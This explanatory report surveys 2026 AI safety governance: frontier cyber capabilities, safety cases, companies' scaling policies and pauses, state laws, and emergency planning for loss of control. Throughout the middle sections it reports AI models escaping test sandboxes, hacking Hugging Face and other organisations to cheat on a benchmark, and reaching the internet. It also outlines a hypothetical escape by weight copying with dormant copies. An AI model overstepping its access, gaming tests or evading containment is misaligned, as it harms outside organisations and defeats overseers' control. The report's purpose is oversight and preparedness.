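Fixing the flaws went more slowly. Anthropic had told open-source maintainers about an estimated 530 serious flaws. The maintainers had patched 75. Many reports were recent, and Anthropic may have missed some patches, but several maintainers were overwhelmed and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Companies repairing their own code did better. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of the browser, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 in an earlier version.

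In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier called the project "a fantastic PR move" and objected that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was withholding the details. Anthropic had a sound reason for secrecy, since publishing an unpatched flaw helps attackers, but the secrecy left outsiders unable to check most of the results. Schneier also denied that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding flaws.

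The research group Epoch AI tried to settle the argument by collecting the public evidence. It concluded in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) that the jump in the ability to exploit flaws is real. Across about 15 tests, Mythos Preview was roughly seven months ahead of the trend (plausible range three to 13 months), while GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. Some people had thought the two models were equal because they looked at an earlier version of Mythos Preview, or at tests on which both models scored close to the maximum.

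Epoch AI was unsure how much better Mythos Preview was than older models at finding flaws. In May, 21 large organisations recorded 262% more serious flaws than their 2025 average, but Glasswing had also sharply increased spending on the search. Older models might have found many of the same flaws with a similar budget. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Elsewhere its false alarms were relatively rare, and it was better at judging which flaws mattered. This saves the people who check reported flaws a lot of work.

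The evidence supports Anthropic's caution more than its publicity, because the skill that worried it most was the one that had clearly improved. But restricting access gave defenders only a short head start. On 2 June Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026), and a week later it released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public, with filters that detect hacking requests and pass them to a weaker model. By late June the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, thought such abilities could no longer be kept out of the wrong hands (Uren, *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, 2026). The value of the restriction therefore depended largely on how much defenders repaired in those weeks.

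### Safety cases

Passing a set of tests shows only that the testers didn't find the dangers they looked for. To make a safety case, a developer has to go further and argue from evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as structured, defensible arguments about deploying a system in a particular context. Other safety-critical industries already used them when *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) urged governments to encourage AI companies to do the same.

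A developer might begin by claiming that a model can't do serious damage during training. That claim depends on smaller ones: the model can't get out of its isolated computers, monitors would notice an attempt, and staff would stop the run in time. The developer has to support each with evidence, such as the results of simulated attacks or a timed drill. Reviewers can then see which claim has the least support.

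On 28 September 2026 OpenAI published guidelines for applying this approach to reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documents before any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model continues. Bu explains that the documents should cover how the company trains the model to behave, isolates it and monitors it. A colleague then writes a dissent report looking for flaws in the argument, and the training team has to answer it. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. Training should pause automatically if nobody responds to a priority alert in time.

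OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because it doubts that it can yet make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power. It says this is because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of AI ability. An engineer who has tested one aircraft part can expect the next part of the same design to behave in much the same way, but a new AI model may do things its predecessor couldn't, as Mythos Preview did with Firefox. Evidence about the old model may therefore not apply to the new one. The leaders with a veto also work for the company that loses time and money when a run stops, so the guidelines ask that auditors have enough access to check the evidence for themselves.

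## What AI companies do when a danger sign appears

When a test suggests that a model is dangerous, the company that built it has to decide what to do, usually while rivals are preparing their own releases. With an if-then commitment, the company makes part of that decision beforehand. It promises to take a stated measure, such as blocking certain requests, guarding the model's weights more closely or stopping development, if a model crosses a stated capability threshold. Holden Karnofsky, an early advocate of the idea who now works at Anthropic, argued in 2024 that such promises let people who disagree about the danger agree on a plan. Someone who expects no dangerous model for twenty years can sign without giving up much now, because most of the burden comes only when a model crosses the threshold.

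Someone also has to decide whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, and someone else should check that decision. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the company from releasing a model at the "High" threshold to customers until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the "Critical" threshold, the framework also requires safeguards during development, even for a model OpenAI never plans to release. A group of OpenAI leaders recommends the safeguards, senior leadership can accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees the result, so everyone involved works for OpenAI or sits on its board.

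Other companies' policies have a similar structure. METR found that they commonly include a promise to halt development if a dangerous ability emerges before the safeguards are ready. They also commonly include procedures for updating the policy, which a company can use to withdraw that promise.

### How Anthropic rewrote its promise

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter levels for more capable models. It defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely blank. Anthropic hoped to fill them in when it knew more about the models that would need them.

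When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3 of its policy, it said it had hoped the policy would push its own staff to finish safeguards in time and that rivals would copy it. It had also hoped that once a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would help persuade governments and other companies to act as well. Anthropic had expected some of the later safeguards to be too hard for any single company, and was counting on governments to help by then.

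The policy needed changes within a year. In its public version history, Anthropic (2026) lists several lapses it found in 2024. It had finished one round of tests three days late, left out some basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, and designed the tests in one area without the safety margin it had promised. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It extended the interval between tests from three months to six, saying that rushing made the tests worse.

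In May 2025 Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards for the first time. The main danger was that people with modest resources and expertise might use a model to make chemical or biological weapons, so Anthropic built classifiers to screen users' requests and the model's answers. The safeguards proved feasible at a reasonable cost. That same month, in what it called a minor revision, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders trying to steal a model.

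Version 3 took effect on 24 February 2026 and changed much more. Anthropic withdrew its earlier pledge to pause if its safeguards fell behind, as The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over 'critical' cyber risk* recounts. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It requires a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that Anthropic grades itself on but doesn't treat as binding. It also requires Risk Reports every three to six months on what the models can do, how they might cause harm and which safeguards are in place. Outside experts must review these reports in some circumstances, though Anthropic said in February that its current models did not yet require such a review.

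Anthropic gave three reasons. First, its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them didn't prove that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies didn't settle the matter, partly because more powerful models were available by the time they finished. Second, governments had moved slowly, and in the United States they had come to care more about competitiveness. Third, some of the higher safeguards looked impossible for one company to achieve alone. The research organisation RAND had described the security needed to stop the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

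Anthropic could have kept the old structure and made compliance easy by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely, but it rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended the change by pointing out that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its commitments, including when competitors failed to match them. He also thought some of the old requirements had been distorting its safety work.

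Critics reply that a promise should bind a company even when keeping it hurts. The timing supports them. On 10 February, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating entry-level AI research, but that ruling this out was becoming difficult and more subjective than it would like. Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to explain how it had addressed the main risks from a model pursuing its own aims. Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway, and two weeks later it replaced the policy that contained this requirement.

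The critics are right from the standpoint of anyone outside the company who was relying on the pledge. Anthropic kept its promises where the safeguards proved practical, but before reaching the levels where it expected to fail, it dropped its pledge to pause. Still, the old text might not have protected anyone either. If no company can meet a security standard, a company that has promised to meet it must either stop indefinitely or interpret its own thresholds generously, which is easy when the tests are ambiguous.

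Anthropic has revised the policy several times since. In April, version 3.1 stated that the company remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, though this does not oblige it to pause. The same version clarified that the threshold for AI that speeds up AI research is a doubling of the overall rate of AI progress, not of researchers' productivity. In October, METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI, which is close to that threshold. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees that helps choose Anthropic's board, request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3, which took effect on 26 May, revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons.

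The roadmap also changed quickly. By April, Anthropic had met two of its goals, including one to launch ambitious research projects on security. Launching a project doesn't show that it will work, and Anthropic replaced that goal with more detailed ones for the projects.

### Why pausing alone is hard

Anthropic argues against pausing alone because of what its rivals would do in the meantime. In a simple game that illustrates the problem, two companies, A and B, each have a model that might be dangerous, and each can pause or continue. The table gives A's payoff first and B's second, and higher numbers are better.

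| | B pauses | B continues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A pauses | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A continues | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If both pause, they lose some income but gain time to make their models safer, so each gets 3. If only A continues, it wins B's customers and gets 4, while B gets 0. If both continue, neither gets ahead and both risk a disaster, so each gets 1.

A does better by continuing whatever B does, because it gets 4 rather than 3 if B pauses and 1 rather than 0 if B continues. The same is true for B, so both continue and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both paused. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to pause doesn't change the outcome unless there is a penalty for breaking it.

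A law can add that cost. Suppose a regulator catches half of the companies that continue and fines each of them 3 points, so the expected fine is 1.5. Continuing while the other company pauses is now worth 2.5, less than the 3 each gets if both pause. If both continue, each can expect to lose half a point, so pausing is still better. But if the regulator catches only one offender in five, the expected fine falls to 0.6 and both companies go back to racing. With these payoffs, the expected fine has to exceed 1 to make companies pause.

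Verification can help even without a fine. Suppose the companies agree to pause for ten months, the payoffs are monthly, and B will resume work as soon as it discovers that A has cheated. By keeping the agreement, A earns 30. If A cheats from the start and B discovers it after two months, A earns 4 a month for two months and 1 a month for the other eight, or 16 in total. If discovery takes eight months, A earns 34, more than it would by keeping the agreement. A breaks even if discovery takes a little under seven months. Outsiders can't easily see a training run, so an agreement needs inspectors or records that reveal one quickly. Cheating also becomes more tempting near the end of the agreement, when a company has less future cooperation to lose.

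The numbers depend on what each company believes. If A fears that its own model could cause a disaster, continuing alone might be worth only 2, and A would be willing to pause if it trusted B to do the same. By contrast, Anthropic argues, in The Next Web's summary, that the world ends up less safe if one company stops while its rivals race. That could be true if the company that stops is the most careful one, but every company that considers itself the most careful can make the same argument.

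Competition law can also make a joint pause harder. In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, backed a call by Dario Amodei of Anthropic to slow development so that safeguards could catch up. This helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). Agreements between rivals to hold back their products generally raise concerns under competition law, even when the reasons are good.

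Partly for this reason, the companies would like governments to take part. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for collective action by AI developers and for government measures that shift incentives and make monitoring easier. The company later proposed shared thresholds at which every developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate. The first would concern how well people can monitor a model, but OpenAI did not specify the level or how a developer would pass the check, as ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes. The US government has shown little interest in slowing anyone down. President Donald Trump agreed with China's president, Xi Jinping, to share information on AI dangers, but told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

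### OpenAI pauses twice

In the game, neither company pauses alone, but OpenAI paused alone twice in 2026. The table shows what prompted each of its main steps that year.

| Step | What set it off | Did the written framework foresee it? | Before or after a failure? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two-week pause of some training | The Hugging Face incident | Only in part, since OpenAI had not declared the models involved Critical | After |
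| Limits on work with Astra, 7 August | Tests that could not rule out Critical hacking ability | Yes | Before any known harm by Astra |
| Pause of the most capable models, announced 25 September and lifted 1 October | A research model reached the live internet on 20 September | No, and the safety case for the run had assumed that this could not happen | After |
| New rules, 18 November | Experience with these incidents | No, OpenAI added them to cover more of a model's life | After |

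The Hugging Face incident happened in July, while OpenAI was internally testing its models' hacking ability. The models escaped their isolated environment and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. They also hacked four other services, which Fortune (2026) says OpenAI did not name. Nobody had told the models to attack these targets. They were trying to cheat on a test by finding answers elsewhere. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

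OpenAI discloses in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that one of its teams saw unauthorised internet access and messages between AI agents in late May. The leaders who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July did not understand what these signs meant. They fixed what they knew about and let the tests resume. The models were inside Hugging Face's systems by 11 July, but OpenAI's security monitoring raised the alarm only on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face made the intrusion public.

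OpenAI might have prevented the break-in by making better use of tools it already had. It had systems that scan a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it did not run them on these tests. OpenAI later calculated that the version of these systems it was using by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world.

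OpenAI then stopped some research jobs and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold longer. When it announced the pause on 18 August, OpenAI cited both the incident and early evidence about its upcoming model Astra. But OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published two weeks later, says the pause followed the Hugging Face incident. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, also dates the pause to July, before OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra. The incident apparently came first, and the capability threshold gave OpenAI a further reason to slow down.

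The framework arguably should have applied to the models that attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards and security standards. In late July, several AI safety experts told Fortune (2026) that the models might already have reached that level. OpenAI took some of the measures that the framework would have required, but it never found that the models had met the Critical threshold. It first applied that designation later, to Astra.

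OpenAI followed the commitment much more closely with Astra. A model counts as Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out that Astra met this threshold. Without waiting for proof, it paused any internal work on Astra that fell short of stricter security rules and monitored all of Astra's work as an agent. The framework required the slowdown, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet the threshold.

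Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face incident in July, so OpenAI acted before this model had done any known harm. But the framework might not have been enough without that incident. OpenAI was already rebuilding the security of its research systems in response, and ignoring a warning about hacking would have been embarrassing roughly four weeks after its own models had hacked another company.

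The August safeguards failed within weeks. On 20 September a research model found a gap in its network restrictions and contacted a public chatbot for help with a research question. TechSpot reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. In August, OpenAI had told its staff to pause an activity if they could not show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was false. If this alert was top-priority, the run should have been paused about two hours earlier.

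OpenAI's safety case for the run assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The model did reach the internet, and the monitoring detected it. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), OpenAI stopped the affected run first and only later decided to pause training, testing and tool use for all its most capable models. It announced the pause on 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites. It said it expected to "hit pause" again as AI develops.

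The pause ended on 1 October. As part of the repairs, OpenAI used its strongest models to attack its own defences. The models found ways out of hardened virtual machines, new routes to the internet and ways to communicate between tasks that should have been separate, according to the headings in OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*. It is better for a company to find such gaps itself than to learn about them from a victim, but these gaps also suggest that the earlier isolation was weaker than OpenAI had believed.

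OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out the rules of 18 November, which cover research, internal use and public release separately. Training now takes place offline. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reports that a job stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, and that staff can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order. The 35-second halt would not have helped much in September, when most of the delay came before anyone stopped the run. The automatic stop would have helped, but OpenAI thought it had one in September too.

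These pauses weaken the game's prediction less than they seem to. They lasted about two weeks or less, and in August OpenAI kept working on its products and smaller training runs. The incidents had also changed the payoffs, because continuing as before could have led to another break-in while the US Senate was investigating the first. The pauses show that a company can pause alone after an incident that alarms it and its regulators, but not that it would accept a long pause because of a test result.

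Anthropic did not join in. It told reporters that its guardrails prevented behaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). By late September, however, Anthropic had admitted that its own agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked three organisations. The leading companies signed a joint letter about "pacing" the frontier, but Axios observed that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping.

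Google DeepMind's rules would not obviously have caught the July failure either. Under the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, the company reviews a safety case before releasing a model that has reached one of its thresholds, which it calls critical capability levels. For models that could greatly speed up AI research, it also does this before large-scale internal use. But the research model that attacked Hugging Face was still in testing, so neither review would clearly have applied. OpenAI's Critical level, by contrast, applies during development. Google DeepMind has also warned that strong security at one company does little good if the rest of the field doesn't adopt it, which is similar to the reasoning behind Anthropic's version 3.

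### Assessors inside the companies

Until recently, outsiders could do little to check whether a company was following its own policy. METR made an early attempt in February and March 2026. Participating companies gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and told it how they used and monitored AI. Each company then approved which of its confidential information METR could publish, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

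In October Anthropic gave six METR staff access much like that of its own employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Redactions mattered a great deal in METR's October assessment of Anthropic's research.

OpenAI followed in November with four groups: METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, they work in a secure environment on the company's premises, within an agreed scope and under rules on conflicts of interest and talking to employees. They publish their own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Including Transluce is a good sign for the scheme's independence, because in September it had reported, without confirmation from OpenAI, that agents apparently belonging to the company had tried to hack a US Department of Education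 website.

Assessors like these might have helped in May 2026, when one OpenAI team had seen the early signs but the people in charge did not understand them. An outside assessor who talked to that team could have taken the matter to senior leaders, if the agreed scope covered experimental models. OpenAI's leaders would still have decided whether to stop the tests.

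## What governments have prepared: laws and emergency plans

Only a government can require a company's leaders to act when outside assessors warn them about a dangerous model. Several governments now have laws that require AI companies to manage catastrophic risks before harm occurs. Most of these laws turn the companies' own safety policies into legal duties. Governments' plans for what officials would do in an emergency are much less developed.

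### Laws that apply before harm occurs

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework for dealing with high-risk situations, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. The framework must cover danger tests and if-then commitments, much like the policies that leading companies had already published voluntarily. A company that ignores its own framework now breaks the law, and the attorney general can seek a civil penalty, according to the California Legislature's digest of the bill.

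But the company still writes its own framework, and SB 53 does not require it to promise a pause. Less than eight weeks after the law took effect, Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause.

Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services, California's disaster agency, within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an authority such as the police within 24 hours, according to the text of the law on the legal website Counsel Stack. They also have to send the agency their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The agency keeps the reports confidential, and the law protects employees who report certain dangers.

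New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, requires a similar framework but sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. Illinois has also enacted a law on safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

The European Union's AI Act places binding duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". Developers can sign the voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply, and those that don't sign must show it by other means. Zhang and colleagues describe an unusual provision in the Code. Developers divide dangerous abilities into tiers, including at least one that no current model has reached, and estimate when their models might go beyond the highest tier, so that the authorities can prepare. Forecasters have a poor record with dates,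 so many of these estimates will be wrong, but they at least give officials a written date to question.

| Law | Deadline for reporting incidents | Who enforces it | Applies from | Can the state stop a model? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | State attorney general | January 2026 | It has no direct power to do so |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | State attorney general, with a new oversight office in the Department of Financial Services | January 2027 | It has no direct power to do so |
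| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Under the Code, two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach | European Commission, through its AI Office | August 2025, with the Commission's enforcement powers following in August 2026 | Yes, the Commission can order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model on the EU market |

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, presents SB 53 as a response to the evidence dilemma. AI companies have much of the technical knowledge, so the state lets them design their own precautions, requires them to disclose the evidence and checks what they claim. Legislators can then use that evidence to write better laws.

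For this to work, the state has to receive the evidence. But Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law did not cover OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. The law's definitions probably explain why. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury, and the break-in hurt nobody. OpenAI published its own account, but a law meant to gather evidence should not have to rely on that. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, before he signed SB 53. State senator Scott Wiener told Pho that SB 53's failure to cover the hack was a mistake.

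California may soon go further. On 18 November the state published recommendations that would let it set safety standards itself, require independent testing throughout training and use, and order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. They would also let it cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) mentions dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped their test environments. The recommendations are not yet law, but Newsom has signed one bill that sets up a system of independent organisations to verify AI systems and another that creates a register of AI auditors.

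The European Commission already has the power to stop models on the market, but this power is poorly suited to incidents like the one in July, which involved an unreleased research model.

China checks models earlier than most countries. Since August 2023, companies have had to register any generative AI model that could influence public opinion, and pass a security assessment, before releasing it to the public. Regulators can therefore refuse a release without proving that harm is imminent. But the assessments mostly concern content, including whether a model upholds "core socialist values". Zhang and colleagues want regulators to add tests for catastrophic risks and to make every frontier developer keep a safety policy with capability thresholds. As long as the assessments apply only to services for the public, they also would not cover a dangerous model inside a laboratory.

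Britain has a respected government team for testing AI, the AI Security Institute, but no law on frontier AI safety. In November, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee pointed out in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that the institute has no regulatory powers and depends on companies' cooperation. They listed ten gaps, including that no law requires companies to give the institute access to a model or report an incident, and that ministers have no power to halt a model's deployment. Two months earlier, the chair of another committee had written to the AI minister to ask what reporting requirements applied to incidents like the one at Hugging Face (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

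On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs that humans had to remain in control of AI (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). He offered four principles: human control at every level, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and the use of AI for good. He also said the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks that month than in the previous six months combined. The principles cover several of the gaps the committee identified, but they are the start of an international discussion and give ministers no new powers.

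### One escape, step by step

Laws about frameworks and reports don't specify what officials should do once a model is outside its developer's control. Suppose a research model at a California company copies its weights one night to servers it has rented in another country. Copying two terabytes of weights over a ten-gigabit-per-second connection would take about 27 minutes.

The AI's developer is the most likely to notice a loss of control. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND report by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), found that detection relies on tests before release and on monitoring by developers, with little independent checking. Detection times vary a great deal even within one company. OpenAI's monitoring took eight days to raise the alarm in July and 15 minutes in September. The cloud provider might notice a new customer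 renting a lot of processors, but plenty of legitimate customers do that.

A government would probably hear about the escape from the company, which might be in no hurry to report it. As long as the copy stays on a server without hurting anyone, the company could argue that SB 53's 24-hour deadline doesn't apply, or even that it has nothing to report. The law's ordinary deadline is 15 days, which is 800 times as long as the copying took. A company that wanted help would presumably call sooner, but one that feared for its reputation might try to fix the problem alone.

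Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold at which a loss of control should trigger an emergency response, and no consistent approach in AI companies' own frameworks. They recommend that governments agree on a definition and on criteria for detection, and that developers write procedures for raising the alarm and practise them regularly.

It is also unclear who would be in charge of a response. California's disaster agency receives incident reports, but SB 53 gives it no power over a cloud company. In Britain, responsibility for AI moved in July 2026, when Prime Minister Andy Burnham broke up the science and technology department and appointed a cabinet minister for AI. A new taskforce that reports to him took over the AI Security Institute, according to Verdantix's *Andy Burnham Has Centralized AI Policy Within His Office* (2026). This brings the experts closer to the person who would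 have to decide, but it does not settle which body would run the response. In December, the Institute for Government, a British think tank, was still calling for better preparation in *Five ways the government needs to be ready for AI disruption* (2026).

China has more emergency plans and rules for AI in place. Its national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Guidelines issued in September 2025 apply the four phases of Chinese emergency law to generative AI and sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. Providers are supposed to monitor their models' inputs and outputs automatically and act quickly when something goes wrong. But the guidelines mostly cover ordinary security failures and harmful content, and Zhang and colleagues consider China's preparations for an AI catastrophe underdeveloped.

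To stop the escaped copy, officials would need the power to make the company that owns the servers suspend the account, preserve the data for investigators, reveal who paid and search its other machines for more copies. Burges Salmon's *Preparing for AI emergencies* reports that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has proposed emergency powers that would let ministers demand information from AI companies, direct what they do and restrict access to models. California's proposed shutdown order might not be enough in this case, because the developer could switch off its own model within seconds and still have no control over the copy abroad.

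*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) describes what containment might involve if the copy kept spreading. The plan targets the data centres, networks, power, factories and robots that an AI system needs to operate. If the system is deliberately resisting people, the measures escalate from isolating particular machines to shutting down networks and denying it computing power, and finally to cutting off electricity. For an accident, such as many AI agents interacting too fast for people to follow, Gruetzemacher prefers automatic circuit-breakers like those that halt trading on a stock exchange. Breaking the links between the agents may be enough to stop an accident, but a hostile system will look for a way around each measure.

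Gruetzemacher leaves out detection and verification, and argues that a response should work even when both are unreliable. That is plausible for the milder measures. Suppose an uncontained escape would cost $10 trillion, and each measure has a 50% chance of preventing that loss. By the rule in the first section, suspending a cloud account at a cost of $20,000 is worthwhile even if the chance of such an escape is only one in 250 million. A network shutdown that costs $20 billion is worthwhile only if the chance is above 0.4%, and a power cut that costs $2 trillion only if it is above 40%. These figures are invented, but the pattern would be the same with any realistic ones. Officials can suspend an account on suspicion, but they need good evidence before they turn off the electricity, because hospitals and water supplies depend on it.

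Stopping the visible copy of a hostile system may not end the incident, because the system could leave dormant copies on other devices and restart when officials relax the restrictions. Gruetzemacher therefore wants officials to eliminate the threat before they reconnect anything, which he doesn't expect to be easy. There is no response plan for a system that has made recovery impossible. That leaves resilience built up beforehand, such as physical switches that people control and supplies of food and medicine that would last through a long shutdown. Such supplies also make leaders more willing to order a shutdown, because fewer people would suffer from it.

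Other governments need to know early, since the copy might already be on their territory and only they can lawfully seize it there. On 9 November 2026 six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, in which they promise shared alerts about serious incidents but set no deadlines, as The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). Neither the United States nor China signed. Two weeks after the signing, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). If the servers were in a country that refused to help, the remaining choices would be to persuade its government or to violate its sovereignty.

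### Ranking risks by likelihood

Governments usually decide which emergencies to prepare for by ranking them in a risk register. Officials estimate how likely each one is and how much harm it would do, then plan for those near the top. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) calls this method "predict-then-act". It appeals to finance ministries because they can't pay to prepare for everything.

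The method works badly when nobody can estimate the likelihood. Britain's National Security Risk Assessment, the basis of its public risk register, leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and risks with a yearly likelihood below 1 in 100,000. The likelihood rule might not exclude an AI catastrophe. The superforecasters' 0.38% chance of extinction from AI is about 1 in 20,000 a year if spread evenly over the years to 2100, and the sceptics' 0.12% chance of an existential catastrophe is roughly 1 in 65,000, both above the cutoff.

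But the risk is probably not spread evenly. Someone who expects dangerous AI only after 2040 might put the chance for the next two years far below 1 in 100,000, and the two-year limit would exclude most of the danger that person foresees. Once the danger was within two years, a government might have too little time to pass a law or train anyone. The government might also not notice that the danger was that close, because forecasters' expected dates have moved by more than a year within a single quarter.

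Britain's public risk register lists AI as a chronic risk, one that causes continuing harm or gradually makes other dangers worse. In February 2026, an MP asked whether the next edition would include loss-of-control scenarios. The minister Dan Jarvis replied that all risks were under review and that AI was already included as a chronic risk, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). That classification is reasonable for the slow spread of AI-assisted fraud, but it gives emergency planners little help in preparing for a model suddenly escaping human control.

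Narrow preparation can fail even when the forecast is roughly right. Britain ranked pandemic influenza as its top risk for years, but its plans did not anticipate the symptomless spread of COVID-19. An AI plan that assumes an escaped model would stay on a few large servers could fail in the same way if the model spread across thousands of small ones.

### Starting from what a response needs

Capability-based planning means imagining many different crises, listing what a government would have to be able to do in each, and looking for abilities that many of the crises require. Military planners and flood engineers have used similar methods for decades. In August 2026, Mengesha and colleagues published a pilot that applied the idea to AI. In the pilot, a capability is something a government might need to do, such as containing a deployed model or obtaining information from a computing provider.

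They chose four classes of threat: loss of control, dangerous concentration of power, AI-assisted biological attacks and AI-assisted cyberattacks. Within each class they varied the scenarios along three yes-or-no axes. For loss of control, the axes were whether the AI was concentrated in a few places, whether the harm was tangible, and whether AI had been improving itself. Three axes give eight combinations per class, or 32 in all, although the final matrix has 28 scenarios. Without such axes, a planner collecting scenarios might end up with eight versions of the same crisis. In an earlier American exercise of this kind, 12 of 15 national planning scenarios concerned terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of capabilities.

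The researchers then listed 65 capabilities but had time to rate only 13. For each scenario, they asked whether the capability would be relevant, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether anything else could replace it. They also scored, on three-point scales, how well the capability would work and how much it would harm others.

The loss-of-control scenarios were the most demanding. Some needed up to 12 of the 13 capabilities, with no substitute for any of them, while the biological scenarios needed few. If a response requires 12 capabilities and each works 90% of the time, independently of the others, the whole response works only 28% of the time. Making one capability perfect raises that to 31%, while raising all 12 to 98% raises it to 78%. If the pilot's findings are right, a government that prepares thoroughly for only part of a loss-of-control incident may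 gain very little until it has prepared for the rest.

The researchers judged that governments would have to prepare 12 of the 13 capabilities in advance rather than improvise them. They found that existing institutions, such as health agencies and cybersecurity centres, could handle more of the response to a biological attack or a cyberattack than to loss of control or the concentration of power.

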